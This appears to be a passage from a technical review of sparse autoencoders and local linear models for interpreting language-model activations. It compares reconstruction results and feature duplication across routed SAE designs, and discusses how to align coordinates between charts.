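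As an atlas, NR-SAE has some of the same limitations as the Switch SAE. All its dictionaries share one mean, so none has its own centroid. Its regions also come from a router that a developer trained to run a language model efficiently. *φ-Balancing* describes the load-balancing loss as the dominant approach for large models of this type. If Gemma's developers used it, that loss has already pushed the regions towards equal traffic.

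NR-SAE did not save time either. It scores one sixteenth as many features as the layout with wide dictionaries, yet its training took 10 to 16 per cent more processor time. Bistras and Johnson suspect the overhead of sorting activations and multiplying many small matrices, but they did not find the cause. The formula for active parameters therefore shows a reduction in arithmetic, which may or may not make an implementation faster. They propose training a new router over the same 128 dictionaries, as in the Switch SAE, which would show whether the language model's own division is better than a learned one or only removes the need to learn one.

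## Reconstruction at equal compute, width and sparsity

Whether a routed SAE reconstructs activations better than an ordinary one depends on what the comparison holds equal. In a FLOP-matched comparison, both perform the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) per activation. The routed SAE computes only a fraction of its features for each activation, so it can store many more of them. In a width-matched comparison, both store the same number of features, and the routed SAE does far less computation. Both comparisons also have to match L0, the number of features active per activation, because an SAE generally reconstructs better when more features are active.

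Mudide and colleagues made both comparisons, while Xu and colleagues made only the first. Both groups worked on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, but they chose very different sizes.

| Comparison | Experts in the Switch SAE | Features per expert | Features in the Switch SAE | Features in the dense SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudide and colleagues, FLOP-matched | 2 to 8 | 24,576 | 49,152 to 196,608 | 24,576 |
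| Mudide and colleagues, width-matched | 16 to 128 | 1,536 to 192 | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Xu and colleagues, FLOP-matched | 32 | 768 | 24,576 | 768 |

### The Switch SAE against dense SAEs

Mudide and colleagues found that, at equal compute, the Switch SAE had a lower MSE and a higher loss recovered than the TopK SAE over L0 values from 8 to 128. It also outperformed the ReLU SAE, which uses a penalty to limit the active features, and the Gated SAE, which decides whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Going from two experts to eight improved the results further. But the extra features take up memory, and the eight-expert version stores about 302 million parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-2 small.

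In a second experiment, they fixed L0 at 32 and trained SAEs of many sizes. Switch SAEs with 8 or 64 experts could often reach the same MSE as a dense TopK SAE with about a tenth of the training compute. Their estimate of the compute for one training step is

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 6\,P\,D$$

where P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of activations in the batch. This is a count of arithmetic, and they report no training times. It also treats every part of the step as dense. Gao and colleagues had already written code that skips inactive features everywhere except when the encoder computes its scores, so a well-implemented dense SAE needs less arithmetic than the formula gives. Routing shrinks exactly the part that remains, so much of the saving should survive.

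At equal width, by contrast, the Switch SAE consistently did worse than the TopK SAE on both measures, although it still beat the ReLU and Gated SAEs in most cases. Mudide and colleagues suspect that several experts have to learn the same feature, which wastes capacity. The Switch SAE did particularly well at low L0. They suggest this may be because the few features that matter most for an activation lie in the same cluster. It also fits the counting argument for local PCA, since one expert has fewer combinations to cover when fewer features are active.

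The gap at equal width narrowed as the SAEs grew. Extrapolating from GPT-2 small, Mudide and colleagues expect that it may become imperceptible in very large training runs. They also say that Switch SAEs can match a ReLU SAE with up to 128 times fewer FLOPs per activation, but this figure leaves out the router. With 128 experts, the router uses 98,304 parameters and the chosen expert uses 294,912, compared with 37.7 million for the dense SAE, so the reduction is 96-fold.

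They also trained width-matched pairs on the outputs of the attention and feedforward (MLP) blocks. The Switch SAE in each pair had eight experts, and L0 was 64. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 features.

| Activations | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
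| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| GPT-2 layer 2, MLP output | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

Mudide and colleagues conclude that routing at fixed width worsens reconstruction slightly on the residual stream and much more elsewhere. The difference is smaller when measured by the relative increase in unexplained variance. At layer 8, routing raises unexplained variance from 1.1 to 1.3 per cent on the residual stream, from 15.4 to 19.7 on the attention output and from 21.8 to 26.7 on the MLP output. These are relative increases of roughly 18, 28 and 22 per cent, though rounding makes the first very uncertain. The residual stream may look less affected mainly because the TopK SAE left so little of its variance unexplained.

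Loss recovered distinguishes the sites, but its scale differs between them. Zeroing the residual stream destroys the model's predictions, whereas zeroing one attention output leaves the rest of the network working, so the same damage to the predictions lowers loss recovered by many more points at the attention output. The MLP output at layer 2 is the most worrying case. Both SAEs explain almost all the variance there and so look equal by that measure, but the Switch SAE recovers 0.701 of the loss and the TopK SAE 0.888.

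### The Scale SAE and its small baselines

Xu and colleagues report larger gains for the Scale SAE, which runs several experts on each activation. On OpenWebText, its MSE was lower than the next-best baseline's by 37.2 per cent at an L0 of 32, 42.0 per cent at 64 and 42.5 per cent at 128. In their abstract, however, they report a 24 per cent reduction compared with earlier routed SAEs. If the Scale SAE beats the best baseline by 37 per cent, it must beat the Switch SAE by at least that much at the same L0. The 24 per cent may be an average that includes lower L0 values, where the advantage was smaller, but they do not explain the calculation.

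The dense baselines are weak. To equal the Scale SAE's compute, Xu and colleagues gave the TopK and Gated SAEs only 768 features, one for each dimension of the activation. SAEs are usually meant to represent more concepts than the activation has dimensions, which a dictionary of this size cannot do. At an L0 of 128, it also uses a sixth of its features for every activation. The Scale SAE's 40 per cent lead over these baselines shows that extra features help when routing keeps the added compute low. Xu and colleagues did not include a dense SAE of 24,576 features, so the comparison does not show how the Scale SAE would perform against one.

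The comparison with the Switch SAE is better controlled, because both designs store 24,576 features and evaluate 768 of them per activation. It suggests that running more than one expert helps. Feature scaling, which spreads out the encoder's rows, also helped in nearly all settings, and with 16 active experts it lowered the MSE by 10.9 per cent on average.

The gains look smaller when measured by the model's predictions. Xu and colleagues tested loss recovered on the biomedical questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. The small TopK SAE, with a thirty-second as many features as the Scale SAE, was slightly ahead at an L0 of 4 or less, and the Scale SAE was ahead at 8 or more. Xu and colleagues describe the two as comparable overall.

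### One Switch SAE, two results

Xu and colleagues also found that the Switch SAE failed to beat the TopK SAE at equal compute, even though it had 32 times as many features. Mudide and colleagues had earlier found a clear advantage for the Switch SAE. Expert size probably explains part of the difference. In the FLOP-matched tests by Mudide and colleagues, each expert had 24,576 features, enough to handle most activations the router might send it. Each expert in the later paper had 768, so a poor choice by the router would do more harm.

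Small experts cannot be the whole explanation, because the dense baseline was the same size as one expert. A Switch SAE could copy the dense SAE's features into all 32 experts and reconstruct almost equally well if its router assigned probabilities close to 1. Xu and colleagues blame redundancy between experts, but complete redundancy would only bring the Switch SAE down to about the level of the dense one. If it does clearly worse, training has failed to find a solution that the architecture can represent. Training was also unstable in their ablations with one active expert, which is consistent with this explanation.

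The sizes in the first table show a sharper conflict. The width-matched Switch SAE with 32 experts in the earlier paper has 768 features per expert, as does the baseline in the later one, and both were trained on the same layer and text for 100,000 steps. Mudide and colleagues found width-matched Switch SAEs slightly worse than a TopK SAE with 24,576 features, while Xu and colleagues found their baseline no better than a TopK SAE with 768. Both results can be right only if a dense SAE gains almost nothing from having 32 times as many features, but the scaling experiments in the earlier paper show that wider SAEs reconstruct better. More likely, one group trained the same design more successfully than the other.

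Mudide and colleagues multiply the balancing term by d as well as by α, while the loss that Xu and colleagues give omits d. This is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the MSE was not very sensitive to α when Mudide and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 100 with 16 and 32 experts. Learning rates or starting values could also differ. Training dense SAEs with 768 and 24,576 features alongside both routed designs, in one codebase, would settle the question and provide the width-matched test that the Scale SAE lacks.

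### Mixtures of factor analyzers against public SAEs

The evidence on MFA's reconstruction comes from one comparison. Shafran and colleagues measured the MSE of their 12 mixtures on 10 million activations from Wikipedia and compared it with the MSE of k-means and of SAEs released by other groups. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B. These use JumpReLU, an activation function that keeps every score above a learned threshold, so the number of active features varies. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides modified TopK SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

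The table gives the squared error per coordinate. Activation size differs between models and layers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 | k-means, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | k-means, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | k-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 1.530 | 0.896 | 1.265 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 7.629 | 4.678 | 6.622 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
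| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

In the version of Shafran and colleagues' paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the largest MFA has a lower error than the SAE at layer 18 of Gemma, and MFAs of all three sizes do at layer 8 of Llama. These results contradict their statement that the SAEs have the lower error in every setting.

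The difference on Gemma is believable but small, at 2.6 per cent. The standard errors are below 0.0001, so chance in the choice of test activations does not explain it. The choice of SAE could, because an SAE with more active features would have a lower error, and Shafran and colleagues do not report the L0 of the one they used.

The Llama result looks like a fault in the measurement. At layer 8, even k-means with 1,000 centroids has less than a third of the SAE's error. K-means reconstructs each activation as one of 1,000 fixed vectors, so it should not beat an SAE that can combine features from a dictionary of tens of thousands.

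Normalization is one possible cause. Researchers often rescale activations before training an SAE, and an evaluation that skips this step, or measures the error in rescaled units, is misleading. The pattern across layers fits an error measured in rescaled units. Between layers 8 and 22, the errors of MFA and k-means grow roughly tenfold or more, while the SAE's grows only 1.7-fold. Rescaling each layer to a common size would remove most of the growth. If so, the SAE's figure for layer 22 is also in the wrong units, and the comparison there is invalid too.

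Massive activations, the subject of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), could also explain the SAE's higher error. These are a few coordinates with values far above the rest, typically at particular tokens such as the first in a text. Because MSE squares the errors, a handful of such tokens can dominate the average. At layer 8, the SAE's squared error exceeds the MFA's by about 78 per activation. If one activation in a thousand caused the whole difference, the SAE would have to miss that activation by a distance of about 280. An MFA or k-means could avoid the problem by placing a centroid on these outliers, if they resemble each other. Shafran and colleagues discuss neither cause. Reporting the error separately for each token position, with the units stated, would show which explanation is right.

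The comparison also leaves width unequal. MFA's one credible win comes from the mixture with 32,000 components, which stores 352,000 vectors, over five times as many as the 65,536 features of the Gemma SAE. The mixture with 8,000 components is much closer in size, at 88,000 vectors, and its error is higher than the SAE's at both Gemma layers. Larger mixtures also need more arithmetic, since both methods compare each activation with every vector they store.

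MFA reconstructs better than k-means, which has 1.3 to 1.5 times the error at the same number of regions. The smallest MFA stores only 11,000 vectors, yet its error is no higher than that of k-means with 32,000 centroids at any of the four layers. Adding coordinates inside a region is evidently a better use of storage than adding more regions.

Ten coordinates are probably too few. In the theory of Canas and colleagues, the exponent at which error falls with the number of regions is twice as large for local planes as for bare centroids, if the planes have enough directions. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 regions cuts the error of k-means by 28 per cent at layer 6 of Gemma, 22 per cent at layer 18 and 23 per cent at layer 22 of Llama. With twice the exponent, the MFA's error should have fallen by 48, 39 and 41 per cent, but it fell by 27, 18 and 30 per cent. We would expect this shortfall if activations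 vary locally in more than ten directions, though the larger mixtures also had fewer training activations per component, which could have slowed the improvement. Shafran and colleagues likewise attribute the remaining gap between the MFA and the SAEs to the MFA's fixed rank.

They do not report loss recovered for any MFA. The layer-2 result for the Switch SAE shows that MSE can fail to capture a lot, so it is still unclear how well a language model would run on MFA reconstructions.

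### The length of the description

Because L0 leaves out an MFA's choice of component, the number of bits needed to write down each description is a fairer measure. A mixture with 32,000 components needs about 15 bits to name one of them, plus ten coordinates. An SAE with M features has to name the k that are active, which takes

$$\log_2\binom{M}{k} \text{ bits}$$

plus k coefficients. Since the L0 of the SAEs in the comparison is unknown, the table covers a range, for the 65,536 features of the Gemma SAE and for the 131,072 of the wider SAEs for Llama.

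| Active features | Bits to name them, M = 65,536 | Bits to name them, M = 131,072 | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 316 | 341 | 25 |
| 50 | 586 | 636 | 50 |
| 70 | 787 | 858 | 70 |
| 100 | 1,075 | 1,175 | 100 |

If every coordinate and coefficient takes 8 bits, the MFA's description is 95 bits long. An SAE with 70 of 65,536 features active needs 1,347 bits, about 14 times as many, and even with 25 active it needs 516. The SAE could activate only four features within 95 bits, while an MFA with 1,347 bits could use a rank of about 166.

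In the MSE table, the SAE's error at layer 6 of Gemma is 26 per cent lower than the largest MFA's, but the SAE almost certainly uses a far longer description. Nobody has compared the two at equal description length, with either a very sparse SAE or a high-rank MFA. The bit counts are upper limits, because they treat all components and all sets of features as equally likely. A code that gave common choices shorter codewords would shorten both descriptions, and might shorten the SAE's more, since features that often occur together are partly predictable from each other.

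The 15-bit figure holds only if one component receives all the responsibility. Shafran and colleagues attribute the MFA's higher error to its use of a single component, but the reconstruction formula they cite for the test sums all the components, weighted by responsibility. Taken literally, that formula requires 32,000 responsibilities and 320,000 coordinates to describe a Llama activation of only 4,096 numbers, though nearly all of these coefficients are probably close to zero. If two components share an activation, naming both takes 29 bits, and the description needs 20 coordinates and one responsibility, since the two responsibilities sum to 1. At 8 bits per number, the total is 197 bits, about twice the length for one component but still well below every row of the table. It is not known how often activations are split this way.

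### Activations unlike the training text

Wikipedia was an easy test for the MFAs because they were trained on The Pile, which includes English Wikipedia. Shafran and colleagues expect the error to be high on text unlike The Pile, but they did not measure it.

A small example shows why an MFA can reconstruct new combinations of features less accurately than a dictionary. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and never occur together in the training text. An SAE learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An MFA places one centroid at each of those points, and its loadings describe variation in other dimensions. A new text that combines the two features produces the activation (1, 1). The SAE adds its two directions and reconstructs the point exactly. Both centroids are equally close to the point, so the MFA gives each a responsibility of 0.5 and returns (0.5,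 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. If it used only one component, the squared error would be 1.

If an activation is displaced from its centroid in a random direction, ten loadings in a 4,096-dimensional space capture on average only about 0.25% of the squared displacement. An SAE also fails when representing new text requires a direction missing from its dictionary, but new text combines familiar features in new ways much more often than it introduces a wholly new one.

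A routed SAE can have a similar problem, because its router may send an unfamiliar activation to an expert that lacks the right features. To test this, Xu and colleagues measured MSE on the biomedical questions for SAEs trained on OpenWebText. The Switch SAE fell further behind, especially at an L0 of 32 or more, while the Scale SAE kept the lowest error in nearly all settings. Drawing features from several experts may reduce the effect of a single bad choice by the router. The dense SAEs in this test again had only 768 features, so the test doesn't show whether a wide global dictionary would have done better than the Switch and Scale SAEs.

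## Comparing features across local models

Two activations are harder to compare in an atlas than in a global dictionary. Coordinate 3 in one chart has no built-in relation to coordinate 3 in another, and two experts in a routed SAE may have learned the same feature under different index numbers.

### Rotating the loadings

The difficulty starts inside a single chart, because the coordinates of a factor analyzer are partly arbitrary. Let Q be any rotation of the R factors, so that QQᵀ = I. Replace the loadings W with WQ and the factors z with Qᵀz. Then

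$$(WQ)(Q^\top z) = Wz, \qquad (WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The rotated factors are still independent and have variance one. The covariance WWᵀ + Ψ stays the same, as do the density, responsibilities and reconstruction of every activation, so W and WQ fit any dataset equally well.

Suppose the loadings are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 0.71, 0) and (−2.12, 0.71, 0). Both versions imply a variance of 9 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second, and no correlation. A researcher who labels the loadings one by one would give each axis its own label in the first version, but in the second version each loading mixes the two axes.

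The data determine WWᵀ, which fixes the subspace that the loadings span and the spread of the activations in each direction within it. A researcher can choose coordinates by taking these directions in order of decreasing variance, as local PCA does. If no two variances are equal, only the sign of each coordinate is arbitrary. But when two variances are close, a slightly different sample can rotate the corresponding axes substantially. This convention also doesn't match coordinates across regions. Coordinate 3 is the third-largest source of variation in its own region, which could be verb tense in one region and formality in another.

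Each of the 32,000 components in the mixture that Shafran and colleagues trained has ten factors, which can be rotated through 45 independent angles without changing the likelihood. The mixture therefore has 1.44 million arbitrary angles. The random starting values of the loadings largely determine these angles, so a second training run could find the same subspaces but different individual loadings, which could then get different labels. Labels for a centroid or a whole subspace avoid this problem.

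### Duplicate features in routed SAEs

Sparsity largely fixes the directions in an SAE's dictionary, because rotating them would generally require more active features to reconstruct the same activations. The decoder vectors of all experts lie in the same d-dimensional space, so researchers can compare any two by cosine similarity.

In a routed SAE, each expert can use only its own features, so when a concept occurs in many regions, each expert has to learn it separately. Mudide and colleagues point out that dividing up the features would avoid this duplication only if features in different groups never occurred together.

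The capacity lost to duplication depends on the number of experts. If g concepts occur everywhere, a routed SAE with M features and N experts can represent at most M − g(N − 1) distinct concepts. With 24,576 features and 100 such concepts, 16 experts could represent up to 23,076 concepts, a loss of 6 per cent. With 128 experts, each would have only 192 features and would use more than half of them for the shared concepts, reducing the maximum to 11,876.

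Mudide and colleagues counted a decoder vector as a likely duplicate if its cosine similarity with another exceeded 0.9. In width-matched Switch SAEs, 5 to 10 per cent of the vectors met this criterion, compared with almost none in the TopK SAE. Duplicates were more common with more experts and less common at a higher L0. The average similarity between each vector and its nearest neighbour followed the same pattern, so some vectors also overlapped partially, below the threshold.

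They conclude that strict duplicates could reduce capacity by up to 10 per cent. The loss is smaller if the copies come in pairs, because one member of each pair is still useful. For 24,576 features, 5 to 10 per cent is about 1,230 to 2,460 vectors. In a 16-expert SAE, those vectors could represent roughly 80 to 150 concepts copied into every expert, or 600 to 1,200 concepts that two experts share.

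To measure how much the experts in a Switch SAE specialise, Mudide and colleagues took each feature in one expert, found its closest match in another, and averaged the similarities. Identical experts would score 1. Random blocks of the same size from a TopK SAE score about 0.2, which they treat as the score for perfect clustering. In a 16-expert Switch SAE with an L0 of 64, every pair of experts scored above 0.2. Some pairs were highly similar, while one expert was dissimilar to most of the others.

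The baseline is, if anything, lenient, because random blocks can separate closely related features that perfect clustering would keep together. Perfectly specialised experts might therefore score below 0.2. For comparison, the closest of 1,536 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.12.

The encoder vectors, which detect features, look more specialised by expert than the decoder vectors, which rebuild the activation. Mudide and colleagues plotted both sets of vectors from a Switch SAE with about 65,000 features and eight experts. They used t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Encoder vectors from the same expert clustered together, while decoder vectors were more diffuse. Some points that looked isolated in the encoder plot were tight groups of duplicates from different experts.

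The encoder clusters may arise because the experts' encoders have no bias terms. Activations in one region share a mean, so a component common to all of an expert's encoder vectors would add a nearly constant amount to every score, much as a bias would. However, t-SNE plots can exaggerate clusters, so this pattern needs a numerical test.

If two features in different experts have the same decoder vector, they add the same direction to the reconstruction, but they may respond to different inputs. Their scores are also not directly comparable, because the Switch SAE multiplies each expert's output by its router probability. A score of 5 contributes a vector of length 4.5 when the probability is 0.9, and 2.5 when it is 0.5.

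### How much the Scale SAE reduces duplication

Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the Scale SAE, which runs several experts at once, reduces feature redundancy by 99 per cent compared with earlier routed designs. They use the same 0.9 threshold. A reduction this large would bring the earlier range of 5 to 10 per cent down to about 12 to 25 near-duplicates among 24,576 features.

The main text gives evidence of a reduction in near-duplicate features but does not show how the 99 per cent figure was calculated. All versions with two or more active experts had far fewer near-duplicates than the version with one. Feature scaling, which spreads out the encoder vectors, lowered the share of near-duplicates further in most settings, and by more than half at an L0 of 16. Xu and colleagues report high similarity between features of the same expert and interpret it as a sign of coherence.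 But near-duplicates waste capacity whether they are in the same expert or in different ones.

A concept needs fewer copies if only a few experts handle it. In a test with 1,500 past-tense verbs, the version with one active expert spread the activations fairly evenly over its experts, while the versions with several active experts concentrated them in a few. That concentration is consistent with less duplication of verb features, but the verbs also differ in meaning and context, and a router could reasonably separate them on those grounds.

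Another measurement by Xu and colleagues shows that duplicate features can make activations look more different than they are. They calculated how much the sets of active features overlapped between tokens, using 13,500 verb tokens. Feature scaling lowered the overlap by 6.19 per cent on average when several experts were active. The single-expert version already had a low overlap, but they dismiss this as misleading because its features are so redundant. Their reading makes sense because two tokens that go to different experts share no feature numbers, even if those experts contain identical features.

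### Translating between two charts

Charts with different coordinates can still be compared because their directions are vectors in the same activation space. Let B_u and B_v hold perpendicular unit vectors that span the planes of charts u and v. A point on the first plane has the coordinates z_u there, and its position in activation space is μ_u + B_u z_u. Projecting it onto the second plane gives

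$$z_v = B_v^\top(\mu_u - \mu_v) + B_v^\top B_u\, z_u$$

The first term accounts for the different centroids, while the matrix BᵥᵀBᵤ maps directions from one chart to the other. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. An angle of zero means the charts share a direction, and an angle of 90 degrees means a direction in one chart has no component in the other. Rotating the coordinates inside either chart leaves these angles unchanged.

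For example, two planes in three dimensions that share one axis and are tilted 60 degrees apart have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees. A movement along the shared axis keeps its full length when projected onto the other plane, while a movement at right angles to that axis shrinks to half its length. In 4,096 dimensions, two random subspaces of rank 10 would have principal angles of about 87 degrees, so even a moderate overlap would be well above chance.

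Orthogonal Procrustes alignment uses data instead. It takes n activations that both charts cover, writes their coordinates as the columns of Z_u and Z_v, and finds the rotation or reflection T that brings the two sets closest together:

$$\min_{T^\top T = I}\lVert Z_v - TZ_u\rVert_F^2, \qquad Z_vZ_u^\top = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad T = UV^\top$$

The second equation is a singular value decomposition, which gives the solution directly. T is then a transport map that takes a direction in chart u to a direction in chart v. Because the fit uses real activations, it gives more weight to directions in which they vary. But a rotation preserves length, so T would map the half-lost direction in the tilted-plane example without shortening it. A researcher should therefore report the principal angles and the remaining error along with T.

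*Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* builds transition maps between curved charts. Each chart has its own encoder and decoder, both neural networks. To move from chart a to chart b, the method decodes a point with a's decoder and encodes the result with b's encoder:

$$\psi_{ab}(z) = \mu_b\big(g_a(z)\big)$$

Here g_a is the decoder of chart a, and μ_b is the mean returned by the encoder of chart b. The formula above for linear charts does the same operation with projections instead of networks. The maps therefore need no training of their own, but a researcher has to know where they are valid. After training the charts, the method fits a Gaussian region, called a portal, where the router gives both charts equal probability.

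A valid translation from a to b and back should return every point to its starting place. The portal loss instead compares the mean and covariance of a cloud of points before and after the round trip. If the cloud has equal variance in every direction, a round trip that rotates it 90 degrees about its mean leaves both unchanged but moves almost every point. The paper acknowledges that the loss does not enforce point-by-point agreement and proposes an optional repair afterwards.

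The experiments used images of digits, clothes and faces, and an artificial surface. They tested whether images stay realistic along a path through several charts, which is easier to achieve than keeping the meaning of each coordinate the same across charts. Two competing atlas methods collapsed to one or two active charts on these datasets.

### Loops that do not close

Good translations between pairs of charts do not guarantee a consistent system. In geometry, going from chart a to b and then to c must give the same result as going from a to c directly. Suppose three charts have two coordinates each, and the transport maps are rotations of 20 degrees from A to B, 25 degrees from B to C, and −30 degrees from C back to A. A direction carried around the loop returns

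$$20^\circ + 25^\circ - 30^\circ = 15^\circ$$

away from where it started. If it began with the label "formality", the same label would now belong to a direction 15 degrees off.

Changing coordinates cannot remove this mismatch. Rotating B's coordinates changes the transports into and out of B by opposite amounts, so their sum stays the same.

| Coordinates | A to B | B to C | C to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
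| Original | 20° | 25° | −30° | 15° |
| B and C rotated to match A | 0° | 0° | 15° | 15° |
| Mismatch spread evenly | 5° | 5° | 5° | 15° |

With these transports, no choice of coordinates makes all three maps the identity, so no exact global labelling exists. An approximate one may still be useful, because one trip around the loop rotates the direction by only 15 degrees, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original. After six trips, however, the direction would be at right angles to the original.

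This kind of mismatch, called holonomy, can occur even when the local models fit well. If an arrow on a sphere moves from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, it returns rotated by 90 degrees, even if it never turns relative to the surface. Flat charts fitted perfectly to the sphere would show the same effect.

### One coordinate system over all charts

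*Global Coordination of Local Linear Models* (Roweis, Saul and Hinton, 2001) adds a consistency penalty to the training of a mixture of factor analyzers. Each component has a linear map from its own coordinates to a shared set of global coordinates. When several components partly explain the same point, the penalty favours maps that give it similar global coordinates. This breaks the rotation symmetry of the likelihood, because most rotations would now make neighbouring components give different global coordinates for the same point.

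Brand (2002), in *Charting a Manifold*, encourages neighbouring charts to have similar subspaces and then merges their coordinates in a separate step. Teh and Roweis (2002), in *Automatic Alignment of Local Representations*, leave an already trained mixture alone. They define global coordinates as

$$g(x) = \sum_k r_k(x)\,\big(L_k z_k(x) + l_k\big)$$

where r_k is the responsibility, z_k holds the local coordinates, and L_k and l_k are the unknown map for chart k. They choose these maps so that each point keeps roughly the same position relative to its neighbours. The problem has an exact solution through eigenvectors, with no poor local optima.

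Its size grows with the number of charts, not the number of data points. For 32,000 charts of rank 10, each global coordinate would have 352,000 unknowns. The corresponding matrix would have about 124 billion entries, though most would be zero if few pairs of charts shared activations.

These methods work best for one connected surface that can be unrolled without tearing. *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* proves that a single flat coordinate space cannot match a closed or disconnected surface one to one. Extra coordinates can help in some cases. For example, the loop of weekdays needs only one coordinate in each chart and fits into two global coordinates. Disconnected clusters are harder because they have no shared points from which to infer a relative orientation. This problem could affect many charts in a language model, since activations in the early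 and middle layers of Qwen3-8B cluster tightly by word.

### Measuring loop mismatch in a language model

Javidnia used ideas from sheaf theory, the mathematics of combining local descriptions into a global one, to test whether charts for a language model fit together. He took about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on encyclopedia text, web text and code, and divided them into 128 k-means clusters. Each cluster had a chart with 32 PCA directions. He linked charts with nearby centroids. The shared points of two linked charts were the activations whose two nearest centroids belonged to those charts.

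For each link he calculated the translation in two ways. Q is the rotation closest to a regression of one chart's coordinates on the other's at the shared points. P is the rotation closest to BᵥᵀBᵤ and uses only the chart directions. The difference between Q and P, which he calls shearing, had a median of 0.206 on a scale from 0 to 1, or an angle of about 24 degrees if every direction differed equally.

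He then multiplied the disagreements PᵀQ around loops of charts and measured how far the product h was from the identity:

$$D_{\text{hol}} = \frac{\lVert h - I\rVert_F}{\sqrt{2k}}, \qquad k = 32$$

Javidnia gives the range as 0 to 1, but the maximum is √2, and a random rotation scores about 1. The last column of the table gives the angle that would produce each mean if every direction turned by the same angle. The top row is the three-chart example.

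| Atlas | Mean loop mismatch | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Three-chart example | 0.185 | 15° |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 12 | 0.430 | 35° |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 0.546 | 45° |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16 | 0.554 | 46° |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 4 | 0.668 | 56° |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 16 | 0.690 | 58° |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16, random chart directions | 1.002 | 90° |

The measurements are repeatable. With the activations and clusters fixed, five random seeds gave mean mismatches between 0.545 and 0.558 for layer 16 of Llama. The mean stayed between 0.537 and 0.576 when the number of charts varied from 64 to 256 and their rank from 16 to 32. This repeatability does not rule out a systematic error in the method.

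The most serious problem is that Javidnia multiplies matrices written in the coordinates of different charts around a loop, so the result depends on arbitrary choices such as the sign of a PCA direction. Each matrix PᵀQ maps a chart to its neighbour by one translation and back by the other, so it begins and ends in the same chart. If the three angles of 20, 25 and −30 degrees were disagreements measured by PᵀQ, reversing one axis of chart B would change 25 to −25 and the total from 15 to −35. Multiplying the transports Q instead would avoid this, because each would begin in the chart where the previous one ended.

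The loop mismatch may also add little information beyond the disagreement measured for single links. When rotations in unrelated directions follow each other, the cosines of their equivalent angles multiply on average. Four disagreements of 24 degrees would therefore produce a loop mismatch of about 0.55, almost exactly the value for Llama, so accumulated errors in individual translations could explain the whole result.

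Some of those translations are poorly determined. When Javidnia repeated the analysis using only links whose regression matrix had a smallest singular value of at least 0.02, the mean mismatch fell from 0.554 to 0.456. This filter is still loose, because a translation with a singular value of 0.02 shrinks one direction to 2 per cent of its length. The filter also reduced the number of independent loops from 84 to 17.

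The mismatch nearly doubled when random chart directions were used as a control, which shows that the PCA directions carry information. The control does not show what a consistent atlas would score. Measuring that would require running the same procedure on artificial data from one flat subspace, with similar noise and sample sizes. If such data also scored about 0.5, the language-model result would be little evidence of an inconsistent atlas.

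The reported numbers also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The largest shearing value in the summary of all links is 0.374, but a test of sampling error on one link gives about 0.70, which is higher than the value for any link in the random control.

Javidnia acknowledges that the mismatch depends on the choice of P and does not prove that the underlying space is twisted. His results are reasonable evidence that two simple ways of translating between charts disagree, but weak evidence that language-model features have no consistent global labelling, especially because the charts use PCA directions that nobody has interpreted.

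Some pairs of charts cannot be linked by any chain of overlaps, which is a more basic limit. With 128 charts, the largest group connected by enough shared activations contained 90. With 256, the largest group contained only 99, and the atlas split into 28 separate groups. Smaller regions left more pairs unlinked, although they slightly reduced the disagreement between neighbours, with median shearing falling from 0.218 for 64 charts to 0.193 for 256.

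Javidnia also measured crowding within a chart as the number of active features divided by the effective number of directions that influence next-token prediction. Crowding had a correlation of 0.63 with interference between features in Llama but close to zero in Qwen and Gemma, so this measure does not yet work as a general diagnostic.

### What the mismatch costs in practice

A feature list for a mixture of local models has to identify both the local model and the coordinate within it. The largest mixture for Llama-3.1-8B has 320,000 loadings, and a search for one concept may have to cover all of them. Features in a routed SAE are easier to consolidate, because a researcher can group decoder vectors above a similarity threshold and give each group one label. The researcher would still have to use judgement for features that partly overlap.

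Circuit tracing, which follows how features in one layer produce features in a later one, also becomes more complicated. If two general concepts in different layers each have a copy in all 16 experts at their layer, the connection between them can appear in up to 256 versions. Each version would be based on fewer examples than the connection as a whole. Mudide and colleagues suggest that duplication may complicate circuit discovery and steering, but they did not test either.

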